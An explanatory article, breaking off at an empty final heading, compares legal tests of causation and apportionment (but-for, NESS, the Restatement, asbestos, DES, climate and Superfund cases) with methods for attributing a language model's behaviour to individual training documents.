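# Attributing model behaviour to individual training contributions in law and machine learning

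## What does it mean for one training contribution to cause a model's behaviour?

Training data attribution means estimating how much each part of a machine learning model's training data affected the model's behaviour. The data may be text, images, recordings or human ratings. A large language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) can be trained on billions of documents, most of which have very little effect individually. Authors and publishers are interested in attribution because they want payment for work that developers used. Victims of a harmful output may want to know where it came from, and people whose personal details are in the data may want them removed.

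Courts dealt with outcomes of this kind before computer scientists did, including river pollution from many factories, disease in workers who breathed asbestos at several sites, and injuries from a drug that many companies made. Judges and legal scholars developed tests of causation for these cases, and computer scientists have since developed their own for training data. The two sets of tests overlap, but they can give opposite results when many sources carry the same content, as is common in training data.

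### From many examples to one set of weights

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers. A large language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random values. The training program draws a small batch of examples and measures how badly the model predicts them, a quantity called the loss. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and draws the next batch. Many developers add a later stage in which paid annotators compare the model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely.

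Training produces a single list of numbers, the model's weights. Nearly every example changes the same weights, and the size of each change depends on the values that earlier examples left. No weight belongs to any one document, and the finished weights hold no record of which example changed what, so anyone who wants to know a document's share has to infer it.

A training contribution is the part of the training data whose effect is in question. It may be one document, a novelist's catalogue, a publisher's archive, everything one person has posted, or all the ratings one annotator gave. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, distinguish attribution for a single output from attribution for a whole dataset, such as the finding that a model improved at some task after training on a certain collection. They also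 separate training data from input context, the text that a system retrieves and gives to the model while answering a question. A news article that reaches a chatbot's answer through retrieval is not a training contribution, even if its publisher also supplied training data.

### Resemblance, support and difference

Saying that an output "comes from" a source may mean that the output resembles the source, that the source supports the output, or that the output would have differed without the source. These claims need different evidence. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses "corroborative attribution" for finding sources that support an output and "contributive attribution" for finding sources without which the output would have differed.

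Resemblance is the easiest to establish. An exact-match test returns 1 if the words of the output occur word for word in the source and 0 otherwise. It requires only the two texts, not access to the model. Worledge and colleagues class exact match as a form of corroboration, but it is useful to separate the two because a source can match an output without supporting it. For example, a quiz that lists 3,475 kilometers among its wrong answers matches an output giving that figure but does not support it. In a copyright dispute, too, copying matters whether or not the copied sentence is true.

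A source supports an output if the output follows from it or paraphrases it correctly. An astronomy page that went online after training ended can support the answer about the moon, although it cannot have influenced the model. Support also does not depend on which model produced the output, so the same sources would support the same answer from a different model.

Whether a source made a difference, by contrast, always depends on a particular model and its training set. The test compares the model trained with the source to one trained without it. Worledge and colleagues describe two ways to measure the difference. One uses the loss, which here reflects how improbable the model finds the answer. The other uses the answer's meaning. By that measure, a source made a difference if the model without it would reply "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would reply "3,475,000 meters", which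 is the same length as the original answer. When they wrote, existing methods for language models used the loss.

A training document can closely match an output but have little influence on it, or the reverse. Attribution methods sometimes flag documents unrelated to the output's subject, and a document that matches the output exactly may have made no difference because many others contained the same sentence. Worledge and colleagues therefore call an output memorised only if it exactly matches a training example and that example strongly influenced it.

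### The but-for test and the leave-one-out effect

The but-for test is the legal counterpart of the claim about difference. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, a person's conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. A harm can have any number of but-for causes, as long as each was necessary.

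Engineers have a close equivalent in the leave-one-out effect. If *D* is the training set, *c* the contribution and *b* some measure of the model's behaviour, the effect is *b*(*D*) − *b*(*D* without *c*), with everything else about the training kept the same. Two training runs on identical data still differ somewhat because of random starting weights, data order and hardware, so researchers usually average over several runs. That average describes the training procedure rather than the one model that gave the disputed answer. Worledge and colleagues give a separate formula for that model, which keeps it fixed and averages only over models trained without the contribution. A court considering a particular harmful output would presumably want this second formula.

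Lawyers know the weaknesses of such comparisons well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates two of them with a defendant who destroys the life preserver on a tug, after which a crewman falls overboard and drowns. A court can only speculate about whether anyone would have thrown the preserver in time and near enough to him. Machine learning has an advantage here because a developer can in principle retrain the model without the contribution and see whether its behaviour changes, though this is prohibitively expensive for a large model.

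The other weakness is that the imagined alternative is vague. If the defendant had not destroyed the life preserver, heavy seas might have destroyed it anyway. The leave-one-out effect defines the alternative as removing the contribution and putting nothing in its place. That may be the wrong comparison for a licensing dispute, because a developer refused by one publisher might well have bought a similar archive from another.

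A more serious difficulty is overdetermination, in which more causes were present than the result needed. For example, two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, might join and burn it down. The house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, so neither passes the but-for test, which implies that neither caused the damage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law uniformly rejects that conclusion.

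The best-known repair is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. As Halpern (2018) defines it in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, an event *A* caused *B* if *A* belongs to a set of events that all occurred and that was sufficient for *B*, but would not have been sufficient without *A*. Each fire passes, since it belongs to a set (the fire, dry timber, oxygen) that would not be sufficient without it. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, uses Wright's terms to contrast the two tests. The but-for test requires strong necessity, meaning that the result depends on the cause given everything else that was there, while NESS requires only weak necessity, meaning that the cause was necessary to one sufficient set, whatever other sufficient sets existed.

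### One fact in a hundred documents

Suppose 100 documents in a training set contain a certain fact, and the trained model states the fact if at least 10 of them are present. Let *n* be the number of these documents present, and let *f*(*n*) be 1 when *n* is 10 or more and 0 otherwise.

Removing any one of the hundred documents changes nothing, because *f*(100) − *f*(99) = 0. Each document's leave-one-out effect is therefore zero, and the hundred effects add up to zero, even though the model would not state the fact if all of them were removed. The model still states the fact after 90 documents are removed, leaving 10, but it no longer does after a 91st is removed.

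Every document still passes the NESS test. Any document together with any nine others would suffice, whatever happens to the remaining 90, but the nine alone would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a small legal version of this structure, with three or more factors of which any two suffice and none is necessary, and reports that courts do impose liability in such cases.

Whether a document passes a test for causation is a separate question from how large its share is. If the fact is worth 1 in total and nothing distinguishes the 100 documents, an equal division gives each 1/100. This division follows from symmetry, the principle that contributors who add the same value to every possible group receive the same amount. Cherian's *Data Attribution* lists symmetry among the defining properties of a game-theoretic method. The Shapley value has this property, and gives each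 participant its average added value over all orders of joining. In a random order, a document adds the fact only if it comes tenth, which has a 1 in 100 chance, so its Shapley value is also 1/100.

There is also a measure that looks like a share and is not one. Halpern sets the degree of responsibility at 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes after which the result would hang on the event in question. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any single vote decides the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6–5 each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1. By the same rule each of the 100 documents has a degree of 1/91, since 90 others must go before it becomes decisive. The hundred degrees add up to about 1.1, which is no use for dividing a payment. With only 10 documents in the training set, the mismatch is far larger:

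| Measure, for each document | 100 documents present | 10 documents present |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of all leave-one-out effects | 0 | 10 |
| Passes the but-for test | No | Yes |
| Passes the NESS test | Yes | Yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/91 | 1 |
| Equal division | 1/100 | 1/10 |

The answers also depend on what counts as one contribution. Suppose that 95 of the 100 documents belong to one publisher's archive and five to independent authors. Without the archive, only five documents remain and the model loses the fact, so the archive passes the but-for test that each of its articles fails. If the archive can only enter the training set whole, none of the five independent documents passes even the NESS test, because the archive suffices alone and they never suffice without it. If the developer could have taken the archive article by article, all five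 pass again. Halpern finds the same problem in Wright's pollution example, where one defendant discharges 15 units, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough for injury. Whether the smaller discharge was a cause depends on whether the larger polluter could have released some amount between 0 and 15.

Real models have no known sharp threshold. They assign probabilities to answers, and removing one document in 100 may well slightly lower the probability of the fact. By that finer measure, every document becomes a but-for cause. Lawyers have also tried to deal with overdetermination by describing the outcome more precisely. In the commentary to the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, the test is whether the harm would have occurred in exactly the way it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a description precise enough to remove every counterexample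 seems to make everything a cause of everything else. The same objection applies to measuring small changes in a model's output, because almost any document will have changed almost any output slightly.

Halpern complains that the NESS test does not define "sufficient". In the example, the rule of ten is a stipulated definition. For a real model, researchers would have to find out which sets of documents are sufficient, either by training on many different subsets or by estimating the results of such training.

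Timing can also affect what counts as a cause. If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, only the earlier fire is a cause. Training on documents in sequence is only weakly analogous, because later documents can keep a model from losing what it learned earlier. Even if the first ten documents were enough for the model to learn the fact, the other 90 may still have contributed. Training programs also commonly shuffle the data, and it would be odd to pay or blame only ten authors because their documents happened to come first.

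### Payment, blame and removal

Which of these answers matters depends on why someone is asking. A contributor may want payment, want data removed, or be a suspected source of harm.

A claimant seeking compensation needs to know how much they are owed. Worledge and colleagues note that thousands of authors have demanded compensation for the use of their work in language models. Their paper calls for attribution used for this purpose to find every important contributor and give the same result when repeated, since an omission could have legal consequences. In the 100-document example, nobody would be paid if payment were based on the leave-one-out effect, while the NESS test would show that everybody contributed but not how much each is owed. Wührl and colleagues point out that blanket licences might meet some of creators' financial aims without fine-grained attribution, but a writer who wants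 a reputation as an expert needs to be named.

Someone who accuses a contributor of causing harm needs proof. The contributor may have poisoned the data, which means placing material in it to change the model's behaviour, or may simply have published something false. In an American civil case, the claimant must show that causation is more likely than not, and an attribution score of 0.003 does not by itself establish whether that standard is met. Worledge and colleagues argue that finding faulty or poisoned data requires corroborative as well as contributive evidence, because removing influential but unrelated documents may not change the output's meaning.

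The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a developer could check compliance by looking for any remaining influence of the deleted data, provided that the method misses nothing. In the 100-document example, a developer who had deleted nothing would pass this check, because each document has a leave-one-out effect of zero from the start. And if someone requesting erasure wants the model to stop stating the fact, the developer would have to delete at least 91 documents, most of which other people may have written.

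Most legal doctrine on many small contributors concerns cases with many defendants, so it fits blame for a harmful output better than payment for training data. For example, an American Law Institute rule shifts the burden of proof to the defendants when a plaintiff sues everyone whose wrongful conduct exposed him to a risk and proves that at least one of them harmed him, but cannot prove which. Blame for a harmful output can take this form, with one victim and many suspected sources. Payment for training data instead involves many claimants and one or a few developers.

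This reversal affects the total paid. When several wrongdoers cause a single harm, courts often hold each of them liable for the whole, but the victim collects only once. If 100 authors were each owed the whole value of a fact, the developer would pay for it 100 times. A finding that everyone was a cause can therefore be enough to establish liability, but setting payments also requires a rule for dividing the money. The reason for shifting the burden of proof does not carry over directly either, because it relies on every defendant having acted wrongfully, and the authors have done nothing wrong. A case for placing the burden on the developer would need another basis, most plausibly that the developer holds the evidence. Wührl and colleagues observe that commercial services do not disclose their training data.

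## When does the law treat one of many small contributors as a cause of harm?

The best-known American judgment on overdetermined harm, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Kingston v. Chicago & Nw. Ry. Co* (1927), concerns two fires. Sparks from a railroad's locomotive started one of them, northeast of the plaintiff's property. The other came from the northwest, and nobody could establish who had started it. The fires joined 940 feet north of the property and destroyed it. The judges accepted that either fire alone would have done this damage.

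Under the but-for test, the railroad and whoever started the other fire would each escape liability because of the other's wrong, and the owner would bear the whole loss. The judges rejected that result and held the railroad liable for all the damage.

The owner still had to prove that the railroad started a fire and that this fire reached the property, but not who started the other one. Under the ruling, the railroad could have defended itself by proving that the other fire began naturally, for example from lightning, or was so much larger that it absorbed the railroad's fire. The railroad offered no such proof, and the two fires were roughly equal in size.

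*Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009) quotes a draft Restatement comment saying that most American courts that have since faced the question hold a wrongdoer liable even if the competing cause was innocent. Sebok notes in *Damages* that the Restatement (Third) keeps this rule for causation and leaves the division of liability to a separate volume. The rule matters for training data because a poisoned document may have the same effect as many innocent ones.

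### Contributors too small to do the harm alone

Each fire in *Kingston* could have destroyed the property alone, which is rarely true of a small contributor. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case that Robertson discusses, 26 mill owners each discharged a nominal amount of pollution into a creek. Together the discharges made the creek foul and useless, but no single one was necessary or sufficient to do so. The court held the owners liable by treating them as if they had acted together, since each knew what the others were doing and what would result.

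Under section 27 of the Restatement (Third), a court can reach the same result without pretending that the owners had a common plan. The section's main rule covers cases like *Kingston*, where each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time if the others had not occurred. Each such act is a factual cause. Comment f extends this rule to acts that were too weak to cause the harm alone but combined with others to produce more than enough to cause it. Such an act is a factual cause if it was necessary to at least one set of acts sufficient for the harm, which makes the comment very close to the NESS test.

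In the American Law Institute's example, three people independently lean on a car at the edge of a mountain. None of them pushes hard enough alone to send it over, but any two together do, so all three are causes of its destruction. Robertson applies the same reasoning to the creek by supposing that 20 of the 26 mills were enough to ruin it. Each mill then completes a sufficient set with any 19 others, just as each of the 100 documents in the earlier example did with any nine others. Under comment g, when people absorbed more of a toxic substance than was needed to cause their disease, every exposure before they contracted it counts as a factual cause.

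Claimants still have a good deal to prove, as the Tenth Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, explained in *June v. Union Carbide*. The case concerned a uranium-milling town in Colorado, and 27 of the claims were for cancer or thyroid disease that the plaintiffs blamed on radiation from the mill. One of their experts called a source of radiation substantial if it supplied 5% of a person's total exposure, and the mill had supplied at least that much to each thyroid patient. For each of the other patients, another expert estimated a more than 10% chance that the mill had contributed to the cancer.

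The court held that neither opinion was enough. The plaintiffs had to show either that they would not have fallen ill without the mill's radiation (but-for causation), or that the radiation was a necessary part of a set of causes that probably would have made them ill. Evidence that it *could* have made them ill did not meet either test. The judges added that the data might have supported some but-for claims, although the plaintiffs raised that argument too late, and that the plaintiffs never argued that they had evidence of such a set.

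An attribution score has the same weakness as the 5% figure. It may show that a document had some weight in training, but not that it belonged to any set of documents that would have produced the disputed output.

### When a contribution is trivial

Section 36 of the Restatement limits section 27. A negligent person who made only a trivial contribution to a sufficient set is not liable, even though the conduct was a factual cause. Robertson gives the example of eight people who lean on a car at a scenic overlook. Seven of them each supply 33% of the force needed to push it over the edge, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1%. Three of the others together supply 99%, so Harriet's 1% completes a sufficient set and makes her a cause under section 27. She is still not liable, because her contribution is trivial under section 36.

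The two sections give different results in some cases because the outcome depends on more than the size of a contribution. The table adds a variation on Robertson's example in which Harriet leans on the car with only three other people.

| Contributor | But-for cause? | Cause under section 27? | Released by section 36? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two fires, each sufficient | No | Yes | No |
| One of 26 equal polluters, any 20 sufficient | No | Yes | Unclear |
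| Harriet (1%) with seven others at 33% each | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harriet (1%) with three others at 33% each | Yes | Not needed | No |

Harriet pushes equally hard in both versions, but with only three others, the car would not have moved without her, so she is a but-for cause. The Tenth Circuit points out that Section 36 does not apply to but-for causes. Harriet is therefore safer from liability when more people join in.

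Section 36 is harder to apply to the polluters. According to its comment, a trivial contribution is one that "pales by comparison" with the others in the set. One mill's discharge is tiny compared with the combined discharge of the other 19, but not compared with that of any single mill. If the right comparison is with the total, every contribution in a large enough group is trivial and the victim has nobody to sue, which comment f was meant to prevent. If it is with other individuals, equal contributors remain liable however many there are. The same question would arise for one web page among the billions used to train a model.

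The US Supreme Court's *Paroline v. United States* (2014) shows how hard the choice is when there are thousands of contributors. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse. Two of them showed a girl who, as an adult, sought nearly $3.4 million from him for losses caused by the continuing trade in her images. Thousands of other people also had the images, and she had not known who Paroline was. Nobody could prove that her losses would have been smaller without him.

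The majority in *Paroline* called tests like comment f legal fictions but defended them, because it would be nonsensical for a victim of one wrongdoer to have a remedy and a victim of many to have none. But it refused to treat Paroline as the cause of the victim's entire loss, citing section 36, because his part was very minor compared with everyone else's combined and with that of individual distributors. It also cited a Restatement note that calls it "obviously untenable" to conclude that none of two dozen small contributors was a cause. It decided that he should pay part of the loss, according to his relative role. *Paroline* interprets a criminal restitution statute, so it does not settle the question for ordinary civil claims. *Liability for Mass Sexual Abuse* argues that courts struggle with such cases because they insist on causation tests that fail when a harm is overdetermined.

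Unequal contributions raise another problem. Suppose seven people each supply 25% of the force needed to move the car and Harriet supplies 2.5%. Four of the others can move it without her, while three of them and Harriet reach only 77.5%. She is a cause only if a set of contributions sufficient to move the car may include part of a fourth person's push. Robertson reports that the Restatement's drafters treated her as a cause, and he objects that this departs far from the usual practice of asking what would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The Tenth Circuit found no guidance on this question in the Restatement and did not decide it. The same question arises for the five independent documents beside an archive of 95.

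Robertson would drop comment f. In his view, no ordinary person would say that Harriet did any harm, so it makes little sense to call her a cause and then release her for reasons of policy. He notes that when courts excused trivial contributors in the past, they said the contributors' conduct had played no real part in the damage. He also wrote that he had found no judgment using the comment's approach. That objection is weaker now, because the Tenth Circuit adopted the approach that same year in predicting how Colorado's courts would rule.

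### Material contribution and increased risk in English law

English courts can treat a small contribution as a cause without considering sufficient sets. The leading case is *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw*, a Scottish appeal decided in 1956 by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Wardlaw, a steel worker, developed the lung disease pneumoconiosis from breathing silica dust. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and his employer was not at fault for it because no known equipment could have removed it. The rest came from grinders whose dust-extraction system the employer had failed to keep clear.

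The House of Lords held the employer liable because dust from the grinders had made a material contribution to the disease. Any contribution was material unless it was so small that the law would disregard it. Wardlaw had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the grinder dust had contributed to his illness, but not that it was most of the dust he breathed or that he would have stayed healthy without it.

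That was possible because silica builds up in the lungs and all the dust contributes to the disease. By contrast, greater exposure to asbestos makes mesothelioma, a cancer, more likely but not more severe, and scientists cannot tell which fibres started it. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos while working for more than one negligent employer. They could not prove that any particular employer's asbestos had contributed to the cancer, so they could not rely on *Bonnington*.

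In *Fairchild*, the House of Lords allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the workers' risk of the disease. A claimant who relies on *Fairchild* must still prove that the defendant wrongfully exposed him to asbestos, that this exposure materially increased the risk, and that science cannot establish whose asbestos was responsible. Later judges have kept the exception narrow, but the increase in risk need not be large. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld a claim for a woman whose exposure at work had added only 18% to her risk from asbestos in the general atmosphere.

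A document that slightly raises the probability of a harmful output resembles an exposure that slightly raises the risk of cancer. But in *Fairchild*, the court relaxed the usual rule because proof was scientifically impossible and the defendants had all acted wrongfully. Neither reason applies easily to training data, since retraining a model to test a document's effect is expensive but possible, and most authors have done nothing wrong.

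### How American courts treat asbestos exposure

American courts faced the same gap in scientific knowledge and generally demanded more evidence about each defendant's product. Many use the frequency, regularity and proximity test, which a federal appeals court set out in *Lohrmann v. Pittsburgh Corning* (1986). The claimant must show regular exposure to a particular product, over an extended period, near the place where he worked. He can meet this test with a record of his jobs and the materials used on them, without measuring how much asbestos he breathed.

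Texas requires more, as *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific Corporation* shows. Timothy Bostic died of mesothelioma in 2003. His relatives sued Georgia-Pacific and 39 other defendants, and said he had used Georgia-Pacific's drywall compound as a child and teenager. A jury assigned the company 75% of the causation, and the trial court awarded the family about $11.6 million in total. In 2014, the Texas Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the evidence of causation was too weak and that the family should receive nothing.

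The majority did agree with the family that they need not prove Bostic would have stayed healthy but for Georgia-Pacific's asbestos, because no one can trace the fibres that cause a cancer. They had to prove instead that the exposure was a "substantial factor" in the disease. This older term has caused confusion, and the Restatement (Third) dropped it as a general test. *Court critiques the substantial fact* (Garmisa, 2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts followed the Restatement and preferred the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

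In *Bostic*, the court rejected the theory that any exposure to a defendant's asbestos, however small, is enough to make it a cause of disease. Everyone breathes some asbestos, and the family's own expert testified that ordinary background levels do not cause disease. The majority also thought it illogical that, under this theory, a background dose of 20 units would be harmless but a defendant's dose of 2 added to a background of 5 would be a cause.

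In Texas, a claimant must prove more than the frequency, regularity and proximity of exposure. The claimant must also give the approximate dose from each defendant's product and show that the product was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Without direct proof of causation, the claimant needs reliable evidence that the product more than doubled their risk.

The doubling rule comes from the ordinary civil standard of proof. The Texas Supreme Court explained it with a disease that affects 6 in 1,000 people who do not take a certain drug. If 9 in 1,000 people who take the drug have the disease, about six of those nine would have had it anyway, so the chance that the drug caused a given case is one in three. If more than 12 in 1,000 people who take the drug have the disease, the drug is more likely than not the cause of a given case. The American Law Institute reports that courts generally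 let a jury decide causation when a study shows more than a doubling of risk, but it warns that group studies cannot identify which individuals became ill because of the exposure.

By the same arithmetic, an 18% increase in risk means a chance of about 15% that the exposure caused the disease. The claim that succeeded in *Sienkiewicz* would therefore probably have failed in Texas.

The doubling rule also brings back part of the problem the court avoided by dropping the but-for test. Suppose a worker used ten products and each added half the background risk. If the risks add up, the ten together raised the worker's risk to six times the background level, but no single product doubled it, so every manufacturer could escape liability. Even a doubled risk is not always enough. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Texas Supreme Court requires proof of causation in asbestos cases* describes an example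 from the judgment in which one product more than doubles the risk but is not a substantial factor, because another source multiplies the risk by 10,000.

Justice Lehrmann dissented. According to the Washington Examiner's *Texas SC rejects ‘every exposure’ theory in asbestos case*, she agreed that exposure to some unspecified quantity of asbestos is not enough, and wrote that no one had argued otherwise. She thought the majority had misunderstood the experts.

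### A 0.38% share of the world's emissions

Climate litigation involves far more contributors than asbestos litigation. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE over the flood danger from Lake Palcacocha, above his home. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* reports that he put RWE's share of global greenhouse gas emissions at 0.47% when he began the case. The figure had fallen to 0.38% by the final decision. He asked RWE to pay the same percentage of the cost of protecting his property, roughly €17,000.

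The Regional Court of Essen dismissed the claim in 2016 on reasoning close to the but-for test. According to Ashurst's summary of the ruling, the flood risk would remain without RWE's emissions, and even a major emitter adds too little to make a significant difference. The judges also thought that emissions from different companies mix too thoroughly for anyone to attribute a particular harm to a particular emitter.

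On 28 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm also dismissed the claim, but it disagreed with that reasoning. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) reports the court's view that a small but not negligible contribution to global emissions can create liability, even if the emissions were lawful. The claim relied on a provision of the German Civil Code that lets owners act against an imminent interference with their property. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that whoever is responsible for the interference must pay to remove it regardless of fault.

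Lliuya lost because he could not prove a serious threat to his own property, not because of the size of RWE's share. The court-appointed experts put the probability of a flood reaching his property at 1% over the next 30 years, according to Common Dreams' *Climate case against RWE* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) reports that Lliuya's side wanted to adjust for warming permafrost, which weakens the rock. The adjustment would have raised the probability of a flood wave to 10% or even 20%, but the court did not think it necessary.

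Because the claim failed at that point, the judges never decided how much RWE's emissions had contributed to the melting of the glaciers. According to Vieira de Castro, Lliuya had argued that RWE's emissions raised the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, which warmed the planet, melted the glaciers faster and so increased the risk to his property. Future claimants would have to prove each link in this chain as well as an imminent danger. Schirmer (2025), in *Climate Liability after Lliuya v RWE*, argues that causation is no longer an insurmountable obstacle to such claims.

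Whether 0.38% is negligible depends on the comparison, as it does under section 36. It is a small share of global emissions but very large for a single emitter. The percentage is a meaningful measure of contribution because a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. Training documents vary in their effect, so a publisher that supplied 0.38% of the words in a training set may have had far more or far less than 0.38% of the influence on a given answer.

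The Hamm court's remarks about small contributions do not bind other courts, because they were not needed to decide the case. CMS noted after the judgment that Lliuya could still ask the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, to let him appeal. *Klimaklage gegen RWE*, a note by the German parliament, reports that his lawyer hoped to represent one of his neighbours in a new case. According to the note, the Federal Court of Justice would probably have to rule on such a claim if it succeeded in the lower courts.

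## How do courts and statutes divide a total among many contributors?

Saúl Luciano Lliuya's claim against RWE was for proportionate liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share. He asked for 0.38% of the cost of protecting his property, to match RWE's share of global emissions. The railroad in *Kingston* had to pay for all the damage, although it had started only one of the two fires, because its liability was joint and several, which means that each wrongdoer owes the whole amount. The claimant can collect that amount from any of them, but only once, and a defendant who pays more than its share can usually recover the excess from the others.

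The choice matters most when a defendant cannot pay. Suppose three companies pollute a farm and cause a loss of $900,000. A court finds company A 50% responsible, B 30% and C 20%, but A is insolvent.

| | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | $0 | $0 |
| B pays | $270,000 | $540,000 |
| C pays | $180,000 | $360,000 |
| The farmer receives | $450,000 | $900,000 |

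The last column assumes that B and C split A's half in proportion to their own shares. The farmer could also collect the full $900,000 from C, which would then have to recover $540,000 from B. In the US Supreme Court's *Paroline* decision, Justice Sotomayor described the choice between proportionate liability and joint and several liability as a choice about who should bear the risk of loss. Proportionate liability puts that risk on the victim, while joint and several liability puts it on whichever defendants can pay.

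When developers pay for training data, the missing party is more likely to be a claimant. If half the documents were written by people nobody can find, either the developer keeps their half of the payment, someone holds it for them, or the other writers receive more than their share.

### Division by sales

Until 1971, American doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Years later, some of the women's daughters developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, generally to the same formula, and most daughters could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took.

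The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) introduced market share liability for these cases. Judith Sindell, who had developed a malignant bladder tumour, did not need to identify the maker, but she had to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company then owed a share of her damages equal to its share of sales, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

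Under this rule, a company can pay the right total even though almost every individual payment is wrong. If a company sold a fraction *s* of the pills and *N* women each suffered a loss *L*, its pills caused about *s* × *N* × *L* of harm. Paying *s* × *L* to each woman comes to the same amount, but the company underpays the women it injured and pays many it did not injure. The totals match only if every pill carried the same risk, every victim claims and the sales records are accurate.

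Justice Richardson dissented. He objected that the companies could no more disprove causation than the plaintiffs could prove it, so shifting the burden of proof guaranteed that the plaintiffs would win on that issue.

The majority also did not define a "substantial" share. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb* (1985), the Supreme Court of California decided that 10% of national sales was not enough. Three years later, in *Brown v. Superior Court*, the same court clarified that liability was proportionate, so a plaintiff who sues companies with 80% of the market can recover at most 80% of her loss.

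New York's highest court departed further from causation in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It based each company's share of liability on national sales, and a company could not avoid paying by proving that it had not made the pills the plaintiff's mother took. The court reasoned that liability rested on the risk each company had created for the public as a whole, so a company should not benefit merely because its pills were easy to recognise or it had supplied only certain pharmacies.

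Suppose 100 women each lose $1 million and a company sold 10% of the pills, so it caused about $10 million of harm. It can prove that it did not injure 40 of the women, but none of the other 60 can identify the maker of her mother's pills. If the company pays 10% of the losses of those 60, it pays $6 million and avoids liability for the other $4 million or so of harm it caused. Under *Hymowitz* it pays 10% of all 100 women's losses, or $10 million. But a woman may then collect from a company that everyone agrees did not injure her. Judge Mollen, who dissented in part, would have let such a company avoid liability to her.

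The highest courts of Illinois and Iowa rejected market share liability for DES. Pennsylvania's supreme court refused to apply it to lead paint in *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), partly because the makers' pigments differed in how readily the body absorbed them, so a company's share of sales was a poor measure of the risk it created.

### Division by exposure

*Fairchild* established that an employer who had only increased a worker's risk of mesothelioma could be liable, but it did not settle how much that employer owed. The House of Lords addressed that question in *Barker v Corus* (2006). Barker had breathed asbestos for a few weeks while working for a company that later became insolvent, for six months at a company whose liabilities had passed to Corus, and on three short jobs while self-employed.

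The majority held that each employer owed damages only in proportion to its share of the total risk. Courts could estimate that share from the length and intensity of each exposure and the type of asbestos. The judges reasoned that employers who were liable only for creating a risk should pay only for the risk they had created.

An employer's share depends heavily on what the court counts. If it counts only time, an employer responsible for six of a worker's 60 months of exposure owes 10%. If it also counts concentration, and the air at that workplace held five times as much asbestos as elsewhere, the share is 30/84, or about 36%. But decades later, nobody may know how much asbestos was in the air.

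Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, by which time many employers have closed and their insurers may be impossible to trace. Under *Barker*, victims could not recover those employers' shares of the damages. Parliament objected to this effect on victims and, within three months of the decision, passed the Compensation Act 2006, which made liability for mesothelioma joint and several again, including for earlier exposures.

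The Act kept division by exposure for claims between employers. When one employer seeks money from another, the court must consider how long each exposed the worker, unless the employers agree on a different basis or the court finds one more appropriate. The proportionate rule also still applies to some other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal applied it to a lung cancer death. The six employers the man's family sued were together responsible for 35.2% of his asbestos exposure, so they owed only that share of the damages.

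### Division by area, time and type of chemical

The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes several kinds of party, including landowners, liable for cleaning up polluted land. Courts usually impose joint and several liability under this law unless a defendant shows a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the US Supreme Court accepted a fairly rough calculation as a reasonable basis.

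The chemical distributor Brown & Bryant had polluted a site in Arvin, California. It owned most of the land and leased the rest from two railroads. By 1998, the federal and Californian governments had spent more than $8 million there, and the distributor was long out of business. The trial judge worked out the railroads' share from three facts. They owned 19% of the land, the distributor had leased their part for 45% of the time it operated, and the chemicals spilled there accounted for about two-thirds of the pollution that needed cleaning up:

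0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 0.06

The judge then raised 6% to 9%, to allow for errors of up to 50%.

Multiplying these fractions gives the right answer only if the spills were spread fairly evenly over the land and the years. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, thought the evidence too weak to show this and held the railroads jointly and severally liable. The Supreme Court restored the 9% figure, citing the trial judge's separate finding that the railroads' land had contributed no more than 10% of the site's total pollution. The governments had to bear the rest of the cost because the distributor could not pay and the Court ruled that Shell, the chemical supplier, was not liable.

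Justice Ginsburg dissented, objecting that the trial judge had devised the calculation without any request from the parties and so had given the governments no fair chance to challenge it.

### One of thousands of offenders

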